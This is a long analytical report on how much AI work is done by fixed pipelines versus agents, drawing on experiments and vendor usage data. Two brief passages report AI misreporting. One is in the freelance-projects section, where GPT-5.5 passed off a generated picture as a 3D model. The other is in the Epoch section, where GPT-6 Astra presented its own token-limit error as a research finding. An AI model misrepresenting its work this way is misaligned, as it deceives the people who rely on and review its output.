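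However, the company may not need an open-ended agent even for the open-ended part. The auditor could spend four hours deciding what to investigate, give the other 36 hours of work to pipelines and bounded agents, and set a new task if a discovery changed the aim. The 4% to 13% is therefore the share of hours that would need open-ended agents if AI did all the work, including making every decision about goals.

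### Work that nobody does yet

The estimate takes today's jobs as fixed, so it doesn't account for companies reorganising their work. A company might, for example, have one manager set goals for ten departments and have software do the rest.

It also leaves out work that would be done only because AI made it cheap. An insurer could reread every claim it refused in the past ten years to look for mistakes. Few insurers would pay handlers to do that, so it barely appears in employment figures, but a pipeline might do it for a small sum per claim. An insurer might also have an agent look for new kinds of insurance to sell in every town in the country and let it choose which ideas to pursue.

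Suppose new work of this kind added the equivalent of a fifth of today's computer-based hours. The open-ended share would fall from the middle estimate of 8.6% to 7.1% if none of the new work were open-ended, and rise to 23.8% if all of it were.

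## Experiments: what pipelines and agents can do

Task data suggest what kind of AI a job might need, but not how well that AI would do the job. If someone can write down the steps of a task, researchers can build both a pipeline and an agent for it and compare them. Otherwise, there is no pipeline to test, so researchers compare agents with people.

### One clinic's reports, fetched two ways

A breast specialist in Brazil used to collect patients' scan reports by hand, looking up each patient on a laboratory's website. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated this job in two ways. One system is a script that makes clicks programmers specified in advance, and the other uses a language model that reads each page and decides what to click next. Each system went through the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, and each time had to download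 71 reports and leave out other documents with similar names.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Correct decisions, out of 456 | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Running cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script's mistakes came from a bug that made it read the wrong part of the page, and they stopped once the researchers fixed it. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the researchers couldn't explain why. That is a bigger problem for a clinic than the accuracy figures suggest, because it can't repair a fault that nobody can find. (Schulz and colleagues also report that the agent collected every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to square with the five it missed.)

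The agent had little freedom. Its instructions listed the steps in order, and it filtered documents by date and keyword using the same fixed code as the script. The script calls no AI model, so if the clinic chooses it, the job is no longer AI work.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. One of the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes but could cost much more. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the agent's entire $0.187 would pay for reading about 23,000 tokens, which a browser agent could use up on a few web pages.

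The laboratory's website also kept the same layout throughout, so the study couldn't test whether the agent copes better with changes. That ability is the main reason to use an agent for this kind of work.

### How many reports pay for a script

These costs cover running the two systems, not building them. Suppose the script costs $3,000 more to build. It saves $0.157 per report ($0.187 − $0.030), so it would pay for itself after about 19,100 reports (3,000/0.157). The specialist would have to process the list of 71 reports 269 times to reach that number. A chain of laboratories that handles 1,000 reports a day would reach it in under three weeks.

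Changes to the website make the script less attractive. The table shows how long it takes to recover the $3,000 if the website never changes, and if it changes monthly and each script repair costs $300. The table assumes the agent needs no repairs.

| Reports a month | Website never changes | Website changes every month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38 months | Never |
| 2,000 | 10 months | 18 years |
| 5,000 | 4 months | 6 months |
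| 20,000 | 1 month | 1 month |

At very high volumes the repairs hardly matter, and at 500 reports a month the script is a poor investment even if the website is fairly stable. In between, the decision depends mostly on how often the website changes.

The agent made 11 more mistakes than the script over 142 reports. If each mistake takes $2 of staff time to fix, the script's cost advantage doubles to about $0.31 per report, and the script pays for itself after about 9,600 reports. Speed matters less here, because the agent could finish the whole list in four hours overnight.

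### Nineteen tasks, built both ways

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison across 19 sets of test problems, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout. For each set, they wrote a fixed pipeline by hand, then gave an agent the same tools and let it plan its own steps. As a baseline, they gave the model each problem in a single call, without tools.

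| Task | Pipeline accuracy | Agent accuracy | Single-call accuracy | Pipeline cost per 100 | Agent cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company accounts (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Applying tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Working with patient records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Applying airline rules | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | $0.97 | $2.40 |
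| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Understanding dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The pipeline was more accurate than the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks and cheaper on all of them. It led by as much as 43 points, on the company accounts, while the agent never led by more than 9. On two of the seven tasks where the agent beat the pipeline, the penguins task and a set of geometry questions, a single call to the model was more accurate than either.

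The costs are tiny compared with wages, so accuracy should usually decide which system to use. On dates, for every hundred answers, the agent got nine more right and cost 71 cents more. That is about 8 cents for each extra right answer, which almost any firm would pay. On the company accounts, the agent cost more and got most of the answers wrong.

Customer service looks like the task in the table best suited to an agent, since each customer reply can change what to do next, but the agent led by only four points. The pipeline already had some flexibility because it used a model call to choose between several preset routes.

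The comparison somewhat favors the pipelines. The researchers spent about six weeks building the 19 pipelines and refining them on practice problems, but gave the agents only a default prompt. When they also refined the single-call prompts, the single-call average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, equal to the agents' average, and much of the gain came from suggesting a procedure to follow. The pipelines' advantage may therefore come partly from what people had learned about each task, and an agent with written instructions could use some of that knowledge too. The agents also often failed by calling tools incorrectly, which newer models may do less.

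Preset steps can lower or raise scores. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose arrangements in which several copies of a model play fixed roles, such as debating an answer or reviewing each other's work. Over ten sets of problems, all five scored lower (67.9% to 74.9%) than a single agent running on the same model, GPT-4.1 (76.7%). One used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. In a sample of 371 maths problems, the discussion in that arrangement turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. But on a separate test that involved looking things up and reading files, an arrangement with a preset planning stage scored 46.7%, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens.

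Kumar and colleagues designed a pipeline for each task, while Fu and colleagues applied the same few arrangements to every task. A fixed order seems to help when it reflects knowledge of the work, but can do harm when it only adds steps.

### Agents that write pipelines

Kumar and colleagues also had AI do the designing. A model takes records of an agent at work and labels each step of the agent's reasoning, for example "verify suspect alibi". It then merges labels that mean the same thing, keeps the most common ones and turns each into a reusable tool that does only that step.

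Next, a strong coding model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, combines the tools into a program. It runs the program on practice problems, studies the failures and edits the code, and the system keeps an edit only if the results improve. The final program is a fixed pipeline that nobody had to write by hand.

The researchers tried this on eight of the tasks. The costs below are averages over all eight, and programs that don't call a model count as free.

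| Version | Accuracy | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with handmade tools | 0.44 | $1.15 |
| Agent with tools derived from earlier runs | 0.54 | $11.17 |
| Human-written pipeline | 0.55 | $0.49 |
| AI-written pipeline with handmade tools | 0.69 | $0.32 |
| AI-written pipeline with derived tools | 0.76 | $0.55 |

The scores for the AI-written pipelines are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best round of editing using the same problems that produced the scores. On three tasks the coding model also avoided AI altogether by writing ordinary code that pulled the facts out of the question and searched for a solution. That raised accuracy at planning trips from 0.21 to 1.00, but it wouldn't work on customers' complaint letters, which don't follow a template. The AI-written pipelines also did better on three sets of story-based puzzles where the researchers saw no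 such shortcuts. The average score on those rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with handmade tools and to 0.68 with derived ones.

In another version of the method, AI replaces a single model call with ordinary code. The code can pass cases it can't handle back to the model. The researchers keep the code only if tests show that it is rarely wrong about the cases it handles itself.

If firms adopt methods like these, agents may do a kind of job only until it becomes common. An insurer could let an agent handle claims for a new type of policy, have AI turn the first few hundred runs into a pipeline, and go back to the agent when something changes. The agent's success would then reduce its share of the work. Cheap AI-written code would help the clinic too. If it cut the script's extra cost from $3,000 to $300, the script would pay for itself after about 1,900 reports.

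The method needs practice problems with known answers to check whether an edit helped, so a firm that can't say what a good result looks like can't use it.

### Freelance projects

Much freelance work is hard to script because each client wants something different. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can do such work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some of the projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

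The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A client who tries an agent first also has to review the failures. If each review takes half an hour, the time spent per successful project has fallen sharply.

| Best agent | Success rate | Attempts per success | Review time per success |
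|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 40 | 20 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 6.3 | 3.2 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 2.4 | 1.2 hours |

When reviewing an agent's work takes 20 hours, hiring a professional is the obvious choice. Cutting review to 1.2 hours would make it sensible to try the agent first on many projects, which could sharply increase adoption.

It does require a client who can recognise poor work. For an architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge had to open the 3D file, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

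These results are for bounded agents, since the client's brief sets the task and its end point. The researchers also put the agent in a preset loop, in which a separate critic agent reviews each piece of work and the first agent revises it until the critic approves it or the money runs out. They added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

### Tasks that take a person a day

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself may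 take much less time.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A firm usually needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. As a rough guide, if an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, 90% on tasks of about 4 hours and 99% on tasks of about 24 minutes. Firms that need 99% reliability would still have to check the work often, for the reason given in the chain model.

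Outside researchers have found the trend more reliable than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could more than double or halve the horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

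Horizons also seem to be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from models' scores on another index, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI's own figures also suggest a large gap. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

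The length of a task may not be what makes it hard for agents. On the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took the professional longer. They can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

METR has added tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a test requires deciding what is worth measuring, so it resembles the work that would need an open-ended agent more than most software tasks do.

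### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The next month Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82%. Still, none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

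An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the part it misses could be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who relied on the report would have had to find the error and repeat the experiment.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Epoch's results therefore agree with METR's, although both organisations do research on AI, which isn't typical of office jobs.

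Epoch also removes tasks that AI has mastered, which makes the test stricter than it looks. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. AI will therefore always fall short on the remaining tasks, even as Epoch automates more of its work.

### Do repeatable tests favour pipelines?

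The experiments in which pipelines won all used tasks that repeat. Kumar and colleagues refined their pipelines on practice problems like those in the final test, so they knew what each pipeline would face. The clinic's website stayed the same. But some letters to an insurer would fit none of the categories the programmers had planned for, and a test without such letters would not reveal the pipeline's main weakness.

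But much paid work repeats. The clinic's task came from a doctor's practice, and the worked estimate from task data suggests that a pipeline could handle 28% to 53% of hours in computer-based jobs. That helps explain why most of the production systems Pan and colleagues studied follow preset steps. A test containing only surprises would be just as misleading about this work.

The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, is biased against pipelines. Each project appears only once, so nobody could recover the cost of building a pipeline for it. A studio that draws fifty similar floor plans a month might well build one.

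Ordinary office requests are difficult for even the best agents of 2026. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from a company that sells automation software, tests agents on more than 600 such requests. Each task sets up a small simulated company, with emails, spreadsheets and customer records, and gives the agent a request that an employee might receive. The score depends only on the state of the company's data at the end. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score in human resources, at 43.3%. Zapier didn't test pipelines on the same requests, so the result doesn't show whether they would do better.

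A fairer experiment would give a pipeline and an agent the same stream of work for a year, including odd cases and redesigned websites, and would count the cost of building, repairs and human review. It should also test a combination, since a firm can send common cases to the pipeline and the rest to the agent. At the clinic's prices, a script that handled nine reports in ten and left the tenth to the agent would cost about $0.046 per report, a quarter of what the agent costs alone. This requires the script to detect the reports it can't handle. The clinic's script sometimes read the wrong part of a page, downloaded the wrong document and carried on without detecting the error.

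## Usage and spending records

Experiments can measure how well an agent does a job, but not how often people use one. Companies that supply AI models have records of how customers use them, which cover far more work than any experiment. But the companies sort these records by product, and a single product can mix conversation, pipelines and agents. Many published figures compare an agent with a chatbot and leave out pipelines.

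### Codex and ChatGPT

OpenAI released its agent Codex in April 2025 as a tool for writing software, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, among people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff. They counted both users and output tokens, the text the models write. The figures below are for the weeks up to 11 June 2026.

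| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex's share of the text is much larger than its share of users because each user generates so much. In organisations, the average Codex user got about ten times as much text from Codex as the average person in the whole group got from ChatGPT.

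Heavy users also explain why Codex wrote 26.8% of the text for the average engineer in an organisation but 88.3% for all those engineers combined. On legal teams, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

Some of this use is not agentic. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, so about two in five were text only. (A turn is one request from the user and everything the model does in response.) In ChatGPT, 21.9% of turns used a tool, such as web search. Johnston and colleagues treat all Codex use as agentic for brevity, and note that tool use is an imperfect sign of agency.

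In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it wrote about 20% of their text, and within another month about 75%, while the company ran training sessions to encourage its use. Johnston and colleagues see this as an indication of what may happen elsewhere once few barriers to adoption remain. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the models unusually well. An insurer could lift its own usage limits, but it would still have to protect customers' records and answer to a regulator. OpenAI sells Codex and employed or paid all six of the study's authors.

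Growth in tokens is a poor guide to growth in useful work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company generated 56 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the amount of research they did is very unlikely to have grown that much.

### Longer requests and parallel agents

Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person without AI. Their sample was 0.1% of the individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

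| Users who sent at least one request of this length in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These figures are shares of users, and a user is counted after a single long request. If someone sends 100 requests a month and each has a 0.3% chance of being an eight-hour task, the chance of sending at least one is 26%. The May figure could arise even if only three requests in a thousand were that long. The share would also rise if people sent more requests, even if the proportion of long ones stayed the same. OpenAI says the estimates show the direction of change but aren't exact.

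Asking for a day's work is also different from getting it. OpenAI's own agents finished only 46% of much shorter research tasks without help.

Few people outside OpenAI run several agents at once. In the week Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day. That total adds up the hours of agents working in parallel, so three agents running around the clock would reach it. It doesn't measure how long any single agent worked without supervision.

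The running times exclude agents that a script starts without a person present. These may be the least supervised agents, so the study can't show how common open-ended agents are.

Users are also writing down more of their procedures. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% in early March 2026 to 26.6% in June. If those skills list steps in order, some of the growth in agent use is in something close to a pipeline.

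### OpenAI's enterprise data and the missing pipelines

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Codex generated 64% of its enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens in June. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that this share reflects both how often people use Codex and how much text its tasks produce. The figure is close to the 63.3% in the Codex study, but both come from OpenAI's records of business customers in the same month, so it adds little independent confirmation.

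Codex use grew fastest outside software. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly Codex users in legal jobs grew 108-fold between February and the summer, compared with 41-fold in sales, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering. Such multiples are easy to reach from a tiny base. If a firm had 2 lawyers and 150 engineers using Codex in February, growth at these rates would add 214 lawyers and 600 engineers. Nearly three quarters of messages to agents were still for coding or for operating computer systems or other agents.

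Use is also concentrated in a few firms. The top tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. If one firm at the June level and nine typical firms had equal numbers of users, the first would generate 48% of the group's output tokens. The 64% may therefore reflect the heaviest users more than the ordinary customer.

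The larger problem is that the 64% leaves out API use, which neither Codex nor ChatGPT tokens include. Firms usually run pipelines through the API, so the figure would omit, for example, an API pipeline that reads thousands of vets' invoices a day. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), the working paper that OpenAI published with the August figures, also excludes the API, along with personal accounts.

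Suppose a firm's staff generate 100 million output tokens a month, 64 million of them with Codex, and its pipelines generate another 100 million through the API. Codex then produces 32% of the firm's AI text. If Codex is so wordy that each of its tokens is worth a tenth as much as a token from the chatbot or the pipelines, it produces only about 4.5% of the value. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth a lot and a long one very little.

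### Inside a Claude Code session

Anthropic can follow entire Claude Code sessions. Its February 2026 study measured the length of each turn, which is how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median was about 45 seconds. The often-quoted rise from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes is for the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

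The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests that newcomers, who doubled the number of users by mid-February, used the product differently, and that people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Both explanations are plausible, and both mean that changes in who uses an agent can hide or exaggerate changes in how much people trust it.

Running time is also only a rough measure of delegation, because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. If models keep getting faster, a user could give Claude a bigger task each month without turns getting longer.

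People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. It asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step. They may also be attempting harder work that needs more correction.

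Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are better evidence of growing delegation than running time is, although they come from people who build the product.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

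That division fits a bounded agent. Claude's 30% share of planning decisions overstates the amount of open-ended work, because planning includes choosing an approach. An agent that picks one of two ways to fix a known fault has made a planning decision without choosing a new goal.

Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, but the number varied with who made the decisions. It was about 8 when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who knew their subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with 5 for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend on how well they can explain what they want, as well as on the model.

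Over the seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21% and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic estimates that the average task in April would have cost 27% more on a freelance marketplace than the average task in October.

The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and agents that work for long stretches without approval are more likely to appear there. This exclusion may partly explain Claude's low share of planning decisions.

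### Why 77% automation doesn't mean 77% agents

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classed 77% of a million API records from August 2025 as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation means the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, or gives Claude only the feedback it needs to finish. Augmentation means the user learns from Claude, works with it step by step, or asks it to check their own work.

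By this definition, a pipeline is about as automated as AI use can be. But a record counts as automation whether it comes from a pipeline reading invoices, an agent working through a disputed claim, or a person who wants a letter translated.

Each record is also a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Seventy-seven automated records could come from processing 77 separate invoices or from one agent taking 77 steps. A better label wouldn't distinguish these cases, because Anthropic can't reliably join API requests into sessions.

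An earlier Anthropic analysis, quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, classed 79% of conversations on Claude Code as automation, compared with 49% on Anthropic's chatbot site, Claude.ai. The share for Claude Code, a coding agent, was almost the same as for general traffic from firms' software, so the automation label does little to distinguish the two.

Automation's share of API use has since fallen while agent use has risen, which suggests that the two are not the same thing. In November 2025, automation still dominated API use, while 52% of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation (Anthropic 2026). By February 2026, automation in the API data had "decreased sharply", according to the Index report that Anthropic published in March. Over the same period, Claude Code grew to a large share of the API traffic in the sample.

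Claude Code may have caused some of the fall. A programmer who corrects an agent halfway through a job is working with it, which counts as augmentation, whereas nobody corrects a pipeline partway through. Anthropic's report doesn't test this explanation.

Claude Code also distorts the count of tasks, because it splits a job into smaller API calls and the Index labels each call as a separate task. This gives agents extra weight, just as counting tool calls does. Some office uses grew too, with the shares of API traffic for sales outreach and automated trading at least doubling between November and February. Researching possible customers and drafting emails to them could easily run as a pipeline, but the data don't show whether it did.

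### The same product, with more left to Claude

In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic measured delegation more directly. A model rated how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code conversations averaged 0.37 points higher than a group that combined ordinary chat with Cowork, another Anthropic product in which Claude can work on its own for long periods. The gap would probably be wider if that group excluded Cowork.

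About two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more when they did the same kind of task in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single user prompt. The other third of the gap came from differences in what people produced.

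Better models explain only part of the gap in delegation between Claude Code and chat. Claude Code users more often chose the more capable and expensive Opus models, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran on Sonnet models. Anthropic infers that the product matters more than the model. But people who want to hand over a whole task may be more likely to choose Claude Code, so moving a firm's staff from chat to an agent might raise delegation by less than 0.26 points.

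The scale also measures how many different results would be acceptable, rather than the choice of steps. Websites and presentations score high because they can vary widely and still be acceptable, and translations score low because the source text mostly determines the answer. A single model call that designs a presentation could therefore score higher than an agent that spends an hour translating contracts.

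In the chat and Cowork data, kinds of output that involve more autonomy also use more tokens. The correlation is 0.68, so differences in autonomy account for a little under half of the variation in token use between kinds of output (0.68² = 0.46). Any count of tokens therefore gives more weight to the kinds of work people delegate most. The correlation is between averages for kinds of output such as apps, recipes and emails, so it doesn't show that a particular email uses more tokens when Claude writes it alone.

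### A service that carries both pipelines and agents

The best records across suppliers come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use more than 400 models from different companies. Both pipelines and agents can run through it. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to separate agentic tokens from the rest. It counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ended by calling a tool.

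| Month | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Other tokens (trillions, calculated) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.8 | 19.6 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 38.9 | 38.0 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 120.2 | 68.2 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 371.1 | 112.2 | 76.8% |

Agents' share rose ninefold in a year. Agentic tokens grew about 200-fold, while other uses grew nearly sixfold. Most agent use is probably new, or comes from people who used to do the work themselves or with a chatbot. Because other uses also grew, the records don't suggest that firms are replacing pipelines with agents.

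The definition both overcounts and undercounts agentic work. A pipeline that always has the model look up a policy number counts as agentic at that step because the response ends in a tool call, while an agent's final report doesn't count because it ends in text.

Agents also reprocess the same text at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 tokens of results. The agent reads 24,000 tokens at the twentieth step, and the 20 steps together process 290,000. Doubling the number of steps to 40 would bring the total to 980,000, more than three times as many. As agents take on longer jobs, their share of tokens will rise faster than the amount of work they do.

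A second measure on the same service gives a much lower figure. From June to October 2026, OpenRouter had a model label a small sample of requests by type. Agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow or planning several steps, used 33.3% of the tokens, and coding used another 33.2%. The average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding request about 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. These averages imply that agent tasks were about 14% of requests and coding about 11%.

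Agents therefore account for 71% of tokens in roughly the same traffic if a tool call makes a response agentic, 33% of tokens if the label determines it, and 14% of requests. Even the 14% figure includes workflows whose steps people may have set in advance.

OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its records would not include an insurer that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The agentic share has also risen briefly before, reaching 15.4% in May 2025 and falling to 8.5% in June. The steady rise began after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 at the end of September 2025, and by the following summer it had lasted too long to be another brief jump.

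### How much of the money goes to agents

Spending should be a better measure than tokens, because customers have to decide that the work is worth the price. But suppliers can't directly see how much of that spending goes to agents.

When a business subscription gives the same person both ChatGPT and Codex, the share of spending assigned to Codex depends on how one divides the fee. Suppose a firm pays $100 a month for each of 100 engineers, who use the two products as the average organisation's engineers do. Splitting each engineer's fee in proportion to that engineer's own tokens assigns 26.8% to Codex, or $2,680 of the $10,000. Splitting the total fee in proportion to everyone's combined tokens assigns 88.3%, or $8,830. Both methods are reasonable, but neither measures the value of Codex to the firm. Measuring that would require knowing how much less the firm would pay for a plan without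 Codex.

API spending is easier to divide, because customers pay by the token. OpenRouter's records show each user's daily spending and tokens for each model, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses both. Converting the agentic share of tokens into a share of spending also requires the relative price of an agentic token. The table applies different relative prices to the 76.8% share from September 2026.

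| Average price of an agentic token, compared with other tokens | Agents' share of spending |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 45% |
| Half | 62% |
| The same | 77% |
| Double | 87% |

Agentic tokens could well be cheaper on average than other tokens. Agents mostly read, and suppliers charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes, often with a further discount for text it has just read. But people tend to give agents the most expensive models. In Anthropic's June data, 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

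Even an exact figure for API spending would still rely on tool calls, so it would not separate pipelines from agents. It would also miss part of what customers pay. For each complaint its agent resolves, a software company might buy $1 of tokens from Anthropic and charge an insurer $5. Counting only Anthropic's revenue would miss $4 of the insurer's spending, while adding the $1 and the $5 would count the tokens twice.

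When tokens get cheaper, usage can rise while spending falls. In the August 2025 API data, Appel and colleagues found that tasks costing 1% more were used 0.29% less than otherwise similar tasks. If price cuts had the same effect, a 10% cut in token prices would raise use by about 3% and lower spending by about 7%. Appel and colleagues call the estimate preliminary, and it compares different tasks at one time, not the same task before and after a price change. Still, the most expensive tasks tended to be the most common, which suggests that price was not the main reason firms didn't give AI longer jobs.

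Figures on computing capacity have a similar limit, because the same chips can run both pipelines and agents. The number of chips in use caps how much work agents could do, but it is little help in estimating their share of the work. Agents could also use most of the capacity while doing a minority of the work, as in the earlier example of the firm with nine pipelines.

Token use tracks the value of work to some extent. In work-related chat and Cowork conversations, Anthropic found that tasks from better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many. A pharmacist's question about a dangerous drug combination may need only a short answer.

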